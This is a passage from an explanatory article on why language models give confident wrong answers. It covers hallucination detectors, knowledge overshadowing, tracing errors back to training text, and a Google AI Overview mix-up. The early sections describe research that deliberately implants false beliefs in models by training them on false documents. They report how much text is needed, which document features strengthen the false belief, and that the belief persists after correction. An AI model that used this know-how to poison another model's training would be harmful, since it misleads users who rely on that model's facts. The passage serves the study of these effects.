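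The number of documents needed to make a model believe a falsehood varies. Under a different training set-up, 128 false statements per fact were enough for the larger Llama-3.1-8B to choose the false capital every time. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, needed far more text. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on false claims, usually one at a time, and varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. The model typically came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Tian and Rizoiu's 1,000 short sentences totalled at most 60,000 tokens over three passes.

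The two experiments also used different tests. Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of two named capitals, while Slocum and colleagues asked open questions and had another model judge the answers. A false answer can become more probable than the true one well before a model consistently uses it in a longer reply.

Some false claims took more training text to teach than others. It was easier to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F than that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which conflicts with much of the physics the model had already learned. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted fairly well whether the training would work. The false claim that Harpers Ferry is in Virginia would probably be easy to teach, since a model is likely to assign it a fairly high probability already.

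Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to see which features mattered. Stating the claim more directly and making the documents more consistent with a shared background story strengthened the false belief considerably. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This fits Krestnikov's contrast between scattered and consistent errors. A model can learn a falsehood from sources with no apparent authority if those sources agree with each other.

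### Where the false answer shows up

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may not use it in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cities. The program uses only the model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. In the game, their answers led the program to the false capital only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time, compared with 0.3 to 6.9% after training on true statements.

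The false beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiments transferred to other tasks much better. A model trained on the cake claim also used 450°F when it wrote recipes or code for an oven, and models often defended plausible false claims in a debate. The variety of the training text may explain part of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used five sentence patterns, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document. Slocum and colleagues found that variety had little effect on how models answered direct questions but made them better at using a claim in other contexts.

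A false association can also affect a model's answers more when the model writes out intermediate steps. Tian and Rizoiu asked three of their trained models 231 questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave the currency or continent of the false capital in 63 answers when they had to name the capital first, but in only one when they gave the final answer alone. Writing out the steps made these models less accurate because one of the steps was the false association.

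A model trained on real misinformation can learn a false association but guess some of the details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages based on these posts, mixed with much more background text. Arson arrests then appeared in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

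Further training doesn't necessarily remove a false association. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on geography text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals made the models prefer the right answer again in almost every case. But where false statements had entirely replaced the true ones, the corrected models still did no better than chance in the game. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that false comparisons planted during pretraining still biased models after tuning.

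Training a model on a falsehood can also affect its other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and found that these models became worse at telling real entities from invented ones. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which a model that has learned one new fact misapplies it in unrelated contexts. The less probable the fact's key word was to the model before training, the more the word tended to spread to such contexts, so a surprising falsehood may do more damage than a plausible one.

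### From small models to large ones

Most of these models are small by current standards. Krestnikov's largest has about 3 billion parameters and Pham and colleagues' has 4 billion. Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model is closer in size to those people use, but they added the false claims after its original training. Falsehoods were also unusually concentrated in some of the experiments. They made up 21 to 35% of the tokens in Tian and Rizoiu's tests of 500 and 1,000 statements, whereas a mistake about one town would be a tiny part of a large model's training text. The ratio of false to true statements about the town could still match the ratio in an experiment, but the experiments don't show whether it has the same effect when those statements make up so little of the text.

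No fact in a fictional biography follows from another, so a model can answer questions about it only from memory. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends using such biographies for this reason, and cites evidence that small models trained on them store facts in much the same way as large ones. Real facts are more connected. A model that has read about Harpers Ferry has probably also read about Jefferson County and the nearby West Virginia towns, which could help it resist a false statement, though the town's history in Virginia could have the opposite effect.

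## How true but uneven training text produces false links

In the experiments above, researchers added false statements to the training text, but a model can also learn to give false answers from text in which every sentence is true. To predict text well, it has to learn patterns, and most patterns have exceptions. If nearly everyone with a certain surname comes from one city, a model that has learned this will tend to name that city for anyone with the surname, including the few who come from elsewhere.

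### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built such a pattern into data about 20,000 fictional people. Each person had a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A probability, ρ (rho), set how strongly surnames were linked to attributes. With probability ρ, a person got the value assigned to their surname. Otherwise, a program picked one at random from all possible values. Suppose the birth city assigned to the surname Howell is Camden, New Jersey. At ρ = 0, Howells' birth cities are random, and at ρ = 0.9, about nine in ten Howells were born in Camden. In both cases, the training text gives each person's birthplace correctly.

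The researchers trained small models on biographies of 10,000 of these people, with 50 sentence templates per person, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. To test error detectors, they took 2,000 people from the training text and changed their middle names to create people absent from it. They asked the models for everyone's birthplace and counted any city a model named for an invented person as a hallucination. Three of the detectors used the model's probabilities, for instance by measuring how improbable the answer's words were. The others were a statistic computed from the model's attention and a probe on its hidden states.

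Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and most did poorly at 0.9. When the people were invented, the models also named the city associated with the surname increasingly often. The same happened when Wang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the biographies mixed with ordinary web text.

Even a small but reliable difference in confidence between real and invented people would have given a high AUROC, so the low scores mean that the confidence values for the two groups overlapped.

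It is less clear that the models did anything wrong. If a new Howell joined this population, "Camden" would be right nine times out of ten, and 90% confidence would be justified. The answer is a hallucination because the person doesn't exist. It is also closer to a stock answer, like naming Virginia for every small eastern town, than to a learned false association, since the models have learned nothing about this Howell.

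### Teaching the models to refuse

Wang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to say "I don't know" by adding questions about unseen people to the question-and-answer training, with that as the correct reply. They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown people with the same mix of names. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people.

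A breakdown for a medium-sized model shows that almost all of this lost accuracy came from the model saying "I don't know" about people whose biographies it had trained on, rather than from wrong answers. The surname pattern rarely led it to place a known Howell from Chicago in Camden. The reason may be that refusal training conflicts with the surname pattern. For a Howell, the model should usually answer "Camden" if the person is known and "I don't know" otherwise, and only the full name separates the two cases. The better the surname predicts the answer, the less a model gains in training from using the full name.

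Models from 100 million to one billion parameters all got worse in this way, and the larger ones were no more robust. That range is narrow by current standards, but there is reason to expect the result to hold more widely, because "Camden" is still the best prediction for a Howell the model has never read about, even if a larger model predicts text better. Extra capacity should help more with exceptions that appear in the training text, because a larger model has more room to memorise them. Results on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, roughly fit this pattern. Larger open models answer more questions correctly, but they don't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

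The pattern can also involve the wording of a question instead of a name. In another test, one wording usually went with one attribute, such as a person's profession. The detector based on the probability of the answer was almost perfect without this link but failed badly when the link was strong.

### People the model has never read about

Models also make confident errors about unfamiliar people when there is no pattern to follow. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies in which a name gave no clue to the person's attributes. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then stalled before it began to learn facts about individuals, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people.

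With 200 equally common universities, a model that knows nothing about a person should give each one a probability of 0.5%, which makes the training penalty about 5.3. If the model instead gave 80% to one wrong university and spread the rest evenly, the penalty would be about 6.9. A penalty above the no-knowledge level therefore suggests unjustified confidence. Zucchet and colleagues found that, for people left out of training, the penalty rose above this level at about the time the model began learning facts about the people in its training text.

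The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had trained on. This fits the results at ρ = 0, where some detectors could tell the two groups apart. A strong surname pattern raises the model's confidence about strangers, which removes much of the difference in confidence.

Zucchet and colleagues don't know which people in the training text influence a model's answer about someone who isn't in it. They suggest that as a network of fixed size learns about more people, its internal representations of their names move closer together and become harder to distinguish. If that is right, similar names should be especially easy to confuse, but the researchers did not test this.

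Training the model on new people also damaged its knowledge of the original 64,000. That knowledge collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing old biographies into the new text improved the final result but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on people the model had seen only rarely raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a similar collapse.

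The order of training text can therefore matter as well as its balance. Updating a model with accurate text about new subjects might weaken what it knows about old ones. The experiments measured accuracy and probability, but not whether the model repeated the same wrong answer, so they don't show whether its errors about the old subjects are guesses or learned false associations.

### A theorem about confidence thresholds

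Wang and colleagues also prove that a simpler model, kernel regression, becomes confident about unseen cases wherever there is a strong pattern. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new point by combining the answers for training points, with more weight on similar ones. In the theorem, each point is a position on a sphere, and its answer is +1 or −1. In some regions the answer follows a pattern 99% of the time, like a surname that nearly always goes with one city. Elsewhere the two answers are equally likely, so the model can only memorise them point by point. The sign of the model's output is its answer, and the size of the output is its confidence.

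Suppose a detector flags every answer whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. By the theorem, with enough training data, the confidence for a new point is very likely to be close to 0.98 in regions with a pattern and close to zero in the coin-flip regions, which have none. Any threshold below 0.98 therefore catches answers about unfamiliar points in the coin-flip regions but misses them in the regions with a pattern.

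The figure of 0.98 is the average answer in a region where +1 has a 99% chance and −1 a 1% chance. A model this confident is right 99% of the time, so most answers that get past the detector are correct, and the errors are the 1% of cases that break the pattern.

The theorem doesn't cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1. The theorem's model fits its training data exactly, so its confidence about each training point is 1. In principle, a threshold of 0.99 could separate memorised points from new ones, though a real model's confidence is probably too noisy for that.

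The proof assumes that the kernel, which measures similarity, depends only on the difference between two points and can represent the true pattern, and that no two training points coincide. The model must also be able to memorise the coin flips without spoiling its predictions elsewhere. It can do this if the number of dimensions grows with the amount of data, or if the kernel has a sharp extra peak for points that are almost identical. If the kernel is narrow everywhere, the model memorises its training data and outputs zero for everything else, which makes detection trivial but means the model has learned no pattern.

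The result extends to neural networks only when their layers are so wide that training behaves like kernel regression. It is a useful analogy for language models but doesn't prove anything about a particular one.

### When common facts overshadow rare ones

The confident errors described so far have mostly been about people missing from the training text. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied facts that are in the text but compete with more common ones. When someone asks for a famous singer in North Korea, for example, a model may name Kim Jong Un, because the link between North Korea and its leader is so strong that the word "singer" has too little effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing.

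In their experiments, a common and a rare type of statement share most of their words but have different answers. One set of training examples described five different events that all happened in Dubai and one that happened in Istanbul. Asked about the sixth event, a model that has overshadowed it answers "Dubai". Zhang and colleagues measured this with a relative hallucination rate

R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

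If a model gives the common answer to 95% of the common prompts and 38% of the rare ones, R is 0.38/0.95, or 40%. Dividing by the rate on common prompts allows for models that have not learned the common fact well either. The experiments varied three things, one at a time.

| Variable | Definition | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Relative popularity, P | Number of common statements divided by number of rare ones | 2 to 100 |
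| Relative length, L | Length of the rare prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it different | 1 to 100 |
| Model size, S | Number of parameters | 160 million to 13 billion |

They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that they could count every statement exactly. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of each variable. For popularity, the relation is

R = α log(P/P₀)

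where α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to the results. Multiplying P by a given factor always adds the same amount to R. If R were 20% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 40% at 25 to 1, it would be 60% at 125 to 1. The relation can only hold over a limited range, because the formula eventually gives more than 100% for large ratios and less than zero for small ones.

To test the law, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on sentences about invented facts, including times, places, logic and negation. They predicted the hallucination rates from the lines they had fitted to the random tokens. The average relative error was 8.0%, so if the actual rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be off by about four percentage points. This is good evidence that the law carries over from meaningless tokens to sentences. But the sentences, like the random tokens, combined common and rare statements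 in known proportions. Predicting a commercial model's errors would require counting competing facts in large, messy collections of text, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't do accurately.

Their evidence from ordinary training text is weaker. They questioned OLMo-7B and counted the relevant mentions in its public training text. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein, but affirmative statements outnumbered negative ones in the text by only about 1.6 to 1. When they asked for female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The text had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, so the model may simply have lacked the knowledge. The published table has five such examples and no error rates.

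Some overshadowed facts are still in the weights. Zhang and colleagues removed words from a question one at a time to find a word that had too little effect on the model's answer, such as "African" in a request for a famous African machine-learning researcher. They then lowered the score of answers that were just as likely without that word. On their synthetic test, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training, so many of the errors were slips on facts the model had already learned. The remaining errors, on about half the questions, could be slips that this method doesn't correct, or could involve facts the model never learned.

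Whether larger models overshadow more also depends on the stage of training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters during training. Overshadowing rose to nearly 100% and then fell as training continued. Larger models both reached the peak and recovered sooner. Early on, the common statements account for most of the training penalty. Once the model has learned them, more of the penalty comes from the rare statements, so training starts to correct the model's errors on those.

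A higher ratio of common to rare statements also led to faster recovery in these tests. This is partly because Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to learn. The models also saw the same statements repeatedly, whereas a rare fact on the web may not come up often enough for a large model to get past the stage of giving the common answer.

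### "Today" in a question about Harpers Ferry

Harpers Ferry can illustrate how the law would apply to real text, though nobody has measured it for this case. Suppose that 500 training passages say Harpers Ferry was a town in Virginia in 1859, and 100 say it is a town in West Virginia today. All 600 are true, and P is 500/100, or 5. The correct state depends on the date, so a model that neglects the date will answer "Virginia" when asked where the town is today.

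The length of the time phrase also matters. If the question shares nine tokens with the historical statements and differs only in "Today", L is (9 + 1)/1 = 10. Replacing "Today" with a six-token phrase such as "In the twenty-first century" would lower L to (9 + 6)/6 = 2.5. The law therefore predicts fewer wrong answers to the longer question, which would be easy to test. A question with no date gives the model even less information about which period is meant.

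The prediction is only about the direction of the effect. Real passages about the town vary far more than these two sentences, and many include other clues, such as its county. The constants from the experiments would not give a reliable error rate for a current model.

### Wikipedia co-occurrence and SimpleQA

For real questions, nobody can set ρ or count every competing statement, so Wang and colleagues used co-occurrence in Wikipedia instead. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on SimpleQA. They ran each question ten times, took the most common answer, and used a language model to pick out the entities in the question and answer. They measured the strength of the link by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of articles that mention both the question and answer entities divided by the number that mention at least one of them.

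The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by co-occurrence. In groups with more co-occurrence, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often across the ten runs. For the two smaller models, the researchers could also test detectors that need access to a model's probabilities or hidden states. All of these detectors got worse as co-occurrence increased, and in the top group most were barely better than chance.

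When asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve was elected to in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Jaccard similarity between "computer scientist" and the ACM was 0.0785, about eight times that between "computer scientist" and the Academy. Wang and colleagues think the model had probably seen the right answer in training, since Adve has a Wikipedia page. If so, the general link between her profession and the ACM was stronger than the specific fact about her.

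This reading of the error is plausible but hard to check. Adve's own name also had a higher similarity to the ACM (0.0006) than to the Academy (0.0002), so the wrong answer could have come from text about her. The researchers report many similar cases but don't count them.

### Is co-occurrence a good stand-in?

The SimpleQA results rely on co-occurrence in Wikipedia, which is only a proxy for associations in a model. Entities usually appear together because they are related, so high similarity often goes with a correct answer. This may partly explain the rise in confidence, since the reported averages appear to combine right and wrong answers. The fall in detector performance is stronger evidence, because the detectors had to distinguish right from wrong answers within each group.

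Jaccard similarity can also understate a strong link between two entities when one is mentioned much more often than the other. Suppose 100 articles mention a town, 1,000 mention its state and 80 mention both. The state appears in 80% of the articles that mention the town, but the Jaccard similarity is only 80/1,020, or about 0.08, and it could not exceed 0.1 even if all 100 articles mentioned the state.

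Wikipedia is also only part of a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often entities were mentioned in training text. Models' judgments of an entity's popularity matched these counts more closely than its popularity on Wikipedia. Counts of pairs in the training text would probably be a better stand-in for ρ too.

A model can also give a wrong answer because that answer is famous, whatever the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives a multiple-choice example in which DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, Marie de' Medici, whose popularity score was about a third as high. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formally separates the two effects by multiplying how often an entity appears by how often a given relation comes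 up when it does. A model can favor an entity that appears ten times as often even if the relation comes up only a fifth as often in that entity's passages. It might choose "Virginia" over "West Virginia" for the same reason, without any special link between "Virginia" and Harpers Ferry.

A language model can learn that two names occur together without learning the fact that connects them. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained models on invented statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The models preferred Copperton to other cities, but they gave it about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly, but only 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts. Training it instead on passages that linked the country and its capital only indirectly, for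 example through a shared colour, raised its score on the combined questions to 92.5%. The results for a 70-billion-parameter model were similar.

Co-occurrence may also matter less later in training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how models connect words with descriptions of the things they refer to, and found that co-occurrence explained the early gains but not the later ones. That task differs from recalling facts, but the finding is a reason not to treat a count of shared articles as a measure of what a fully trained model has stored.

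The objection is weaker against the broader claim that uneven text causes errors, because researchers have changed the text and observed the effect. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the source text, and early in training the models tended to name whichever country they had seen more. When the researchers evened out the number of mentions, this tendency became much weaker and the models learned the right answers sooner.

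OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same stages on ordinary text, although some stages were missing for some tasks and sizes. Other strategies mostly replaced the early preference for frequent names. But late in training, the small models that Chan and colleagues trained on text with natural frequencies were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

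A count of articles that mention both Harpers Ferry and Virginia would be a reason to test a model, but it couldn't replace the test. One test could compare the model's predictions after "Harpers Ferry is in the state of" and "Harpers Ferry is not in the state of". If the model gives "Virginia" a high probability after both, it has probably learned a pairing of words. If the probability is high only after the first, the model has learned the false claim. A model that has learned the town's history might well give "Virginia" a high probability only after the second.

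## Tracing wrong answers back to training text

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose a training text and measured the errors it produced. Others start with an existing model's wrong answer and look for its source. This is difficult because most developers don't publish their training text, and the published text runs to trillions of tokens.

### Did the text contain the right fact?

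In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They then searched large text collections for the source of some of the false statements in those responses and sorted these statements into three types. The Harpers Ferry examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Type | What the training text contains | Harpers Ferry example |
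|---|---|---|
| A | The right fact | A page that places the town in West Virginia |
| B | A wrong fact, or a fact taken out of context | A page that places today's town in Virginia, or a report from 1859 |
| C | Neither | No page that names the town's state |

An error can belong to both A and B, as "Virginia" almost certainly does, since the web contains both kinds of page. The types describe the training text, not how the model behaves. If the text contained the right fact, the error could still be a slip, a guess or a learned false association, because a model doesn't learn everything in its training text.

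One task was to write Python programs, which often import packages of ready-made code. Ravichander and colleagues looked up each imported package in the Python Package Index, the main public list, and treated any missing name as a hallucination. They then searched for the missing names in OLMo's training text, which its developer had published. The other models' training text was not public, so for those models they searched public web text that may resemble it.

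| Model | Text searched | Missing packages found in the text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma, its own training text | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

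The researchers read some of the matching documents to see where the names came from. Some names referred to files in a programmer's own project, which only that programmer can import. Others referred to discontinued packages or to functions inside another package. Like the 1859 reports from Harpers Ferry, these sources were correct in their original setting.

Some of the "hallucinated" packages are real. Two of the Llama models imported "rest_framework", which is the correct import name for the package that the index lists as "djangorestframework". Ravichander and colleagues mention such naming differences but don't count them. Their examples also include placeholders such as "my_class", which a user is meant to replace, and ordinary words such as "container", which would turn up in any large collection of text. The shares in the table are therefore rough at best.

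Questions about US senators showed a different pattern. The researchers asked whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, using only state and college pairs for which the answer was no. A model that answered yes also had to name a senator, so it made a false claim about that person's education. For the Llama models, the senator's actual college was often in C4, which makes these Type A errors.

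The matching rules were stricter for senators than for packages. A package counted as Type B if its name appeared in the text, but a false claim about a senator counted only if it followed from at least one of ten sampled documents. A sample of ten could easily miss a rare false statement, so some of the difference between the two tasks' results may come from the rules.

In the third task, the researchers asked models about "the famous meeting" between two people who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. OLMo-7B complied with about two-thirds of these requests, while GPT-4 rejected almost all. The researchers sampled 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so a learned link between the two people is unlikely to be the cause. The more likely cause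 is the wording of the request, which presents the meeting as a fact.

Ravichander and colleagues did not remove any documents and retrain a model, so they can't show that a matching document caused an error. They also searched only for facts stated outright, although a model could learn a fact that the text implies without stating.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of substitute text by testing OLMo 2, a newer family of models whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in that text, so every wrong answer was a Type A error. The 7-billion-parameter model got 24% of questions from academic passages and 30% of questions from web passages wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model still got 17% and 20% wrong.

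The models may still have stored some of these facts in their weights. For facts about rare entities, a probe on the models' hidden states scored 84%, while the models' own answers were right 54% of the time. The two scores measure different things, but the gap suggests that the models got some facts wrong despite having stored them.

The same experiment shows why a repeated answer is weak evidence of a learned false association. Ye and colleagues also asked the models about events after OLMo 2's release, choosing questions that the models always got wrong without answer options. With options, the largest model was right about 44% of the time. When it answered a question repeatedly, its most common choice made up about 79% of its answers on average. Its training text can't have covered these events, so something else, such as the wording of the options, must have made one choice more likely.

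### Why this wrong answer and not another?

The presence of the right fact in the training text doesn't explain why a model gave one wrong answer instead of another. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give a particular wrong answer because it is better known than the right one or more closely associated with the subject of the question. They asked models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players.

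The six models were GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Ni and colleagues left the Qwen2.5 models, which were too inaccurate, out of the basketball test. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on it, and the association between a subject and an answer by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

About 40 to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, depending on the set of questions. About 20 to 40% co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. Most of the wrong answers met at least one of these conditions.

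If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular by chance, so the popularity figures are less striking than they look. GPT-3.5 clearly favoured famous answers only in the basketball questions, where the median wrong city had a page in 186 languages and the median right city in 75. For films, the wrong directors were less famous than the right ones, with a median of 5 languages compared with 21.

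The co-occurrence figures are lower but more informative. Between 20 and 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject in more articles than the right answer did. This is far above chance, since a randomly chosen director would almost never appear alongside a film in more articles than the person who directed it. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model might, for example, name a film's producer instead of its director, which would be the right association but the wrong relation. However, this explains at most 40% of the errors.

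GPT-3.5 also reused its wrong answers about basketball players. Only 13% of those answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs. Naming a large American city for any unfamiliar player would be a stock answer rather than a false association with that player. But some repetition is expected, because many players do come from the same cities.

The models were often more confident in wrong answers that co-occurred more frequently with the subject. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. The open models had weaker correlations on these two sets, from 0.14 to 0.46, and all the models tested on basketball had correlations close to zero. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation was no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

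This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that confidence rises with co-occurrence, and shows that the pattern holds for films and songs when only wrong answers are considered. Ni and colleagues also used popularity and co-occurrence to adjust the models' confidence. The adjustment lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.77 to 0.25 and made confidence match accuracy much more closely overall.

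Wikipedia may be a poor substitute for training text when the entities are obscure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* compared Wikipedia page views with the number of mentions in OLMo's training text. The average rank correlation was 0.76 for all 2,000 entities but only 0.10 for the rarest half. Looking at only half the entities narrows the range of frequencies, which tends to lower a correlation, but the correlation for the most common half was still 0.41. Ni and colleagues counted Wikipedia language editions instead of page views, but their measure could well have the same weakness.

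### Finding the words that trigger an error

A wrong answer may depend on only a few words of the prompt. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a way to find these words, which they call a subsequence because they need not be next to each other. They define the strength of the association between a trigger and a false output as

Ψ = log [P(false output | trigger in prompt) / P(false output)]

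Suppose a false answer appears in 3% of a model's outputs overall, but in 60% of its outputs when the prompt contains a certain pair of words. The ratio is 20, so Ψ is about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If the words made no difference, the ratio would be 1 and Ψ would be zero.

Nobody can run a model on every possible prompt, so Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the original prompt. In each variant, they replace some randomly chosen tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died" or "founded". They record which variants still produce the false output and use the results to score each token in the prompt. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens, try adding each of the other tokens to each one, keep the 20 best combinations, and repeat.

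One of their examples is a request to GPT-4o to summarise a research paper. The prompt gave only the paper's address on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. GPT-4o could not open the link and described a different paper, the very widely cited "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization".

The trigger consisted of pieces of the web address, including "arxiv", "pdf" and the tokens "141" and "0". Paper numbers on arXiv begin with the year and month, so "1410" means October 2014. The Adam paper appeared in December 2014, so its number also begins with "141".

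Sun and colleagues then put the trigger into unrelated prompts, including a string of words in several languages and a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. They also changed some of the later digits, so that the address no longer pointed to the same paper. GPT-4o still named Adam in these examples. It seems to have linked the general form of the address with a famous paper from about that time, and given little weight to the digits that identify a particular paper. But Sun and colleagues note that other well-known papers can come up instead.

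The method was tested on seven sets of prompts, using triggers half as long as the original prompt. When these triggers were surrounded by other text, Llama-70B repeated the false output 46.5% of the time and OLMo-7B 42.5%. With triggers found by the best competing methods, the rates were 19.8% and 27.5%.

GPT-4o's training text is not public, so Sun and colleagues used OLMo-7B to check whether such links come from training. For each trigger, they found the documents in OLMo's training text that contained it and calculated the share that also contained the false output. This share correlated with how often the trigger made the model repeat the error (correlation of 0.72).

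In one example, OLMo-7B had to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". It answered Elton John, who is English, instead of Elvis Crespo. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely, presumably because he wrote songs for the film. The word "never" did not prevent this, much as "not" made little difference to Zhang, Li and Wu's models.

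A correlation of 0.72 is strong, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained. A long document can also contain both the trigger and the false output without connecting them.

Exact counts have limits too. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) took strings from the training text of the Pythia models and counted how often each token came next. For a fifth of the strings, the model's probabilities almost exactly matched these frequencies. For others, the two differed greatly, although the match generally improved in larger models.

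Chance differences between training runs don't fully explain the gap. Izzo compared copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights and with the text in a different order. Copies of the larger models in this comparison were closer to each other than to the counts. The models did particularly badly on common strings that many different tokens can follow.

### Errors in supplied text

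Some wrong answers don't come from the model's weights. Many systems search the web or a set of documents and pass the results to the model, which can misread them. Models can make this mistake even when they only have to summarise an article. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements in summaries by the better models and found that 83% came from misreading the article rather than adding outside information.

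People who share a name are easy to confuse. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave five models, all now old, short Wikipedia passages about each name and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was an American football figure.

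A fact-checker who looked up each statement separately would find that it was true of one Dick Hanley or another, and would rate the whole biography accurate. Chiang and Lee instead required all statements that seem to be about one person to match a single Wikipedia page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both methods.

| Model | Statements checked separately | Statements checked against one person |
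|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

GPT-3.5 usually wrote a separate biography for each person. In an automatic version of the test, Llama-2-70B scored less than three percentage points higher than the 13-billion-parameter model. These results don't show that the weights link the two Dick Hanleys, because the prompt included passages about both men.

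A more recent product, Google's AI Overview, also mixed up two people. The summary, which appears with search results, falsely called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, and he is suing Google for $1.5 million, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. A Newfoundland man with the same surname had committed the offences. MacIsaac also lost a concert because of the error, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

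Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* quotes Google as saying that it improves its features using cases where they "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The article adds that MacIsaac's allegations have not yet been proven in court. Google's response suggests that the system misread pages about the other man, but a false association in the model's weights could also have contributed. Asking the same model about MacIsaac with search turned off would help distinguish between these causes.

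### Errors in the weights

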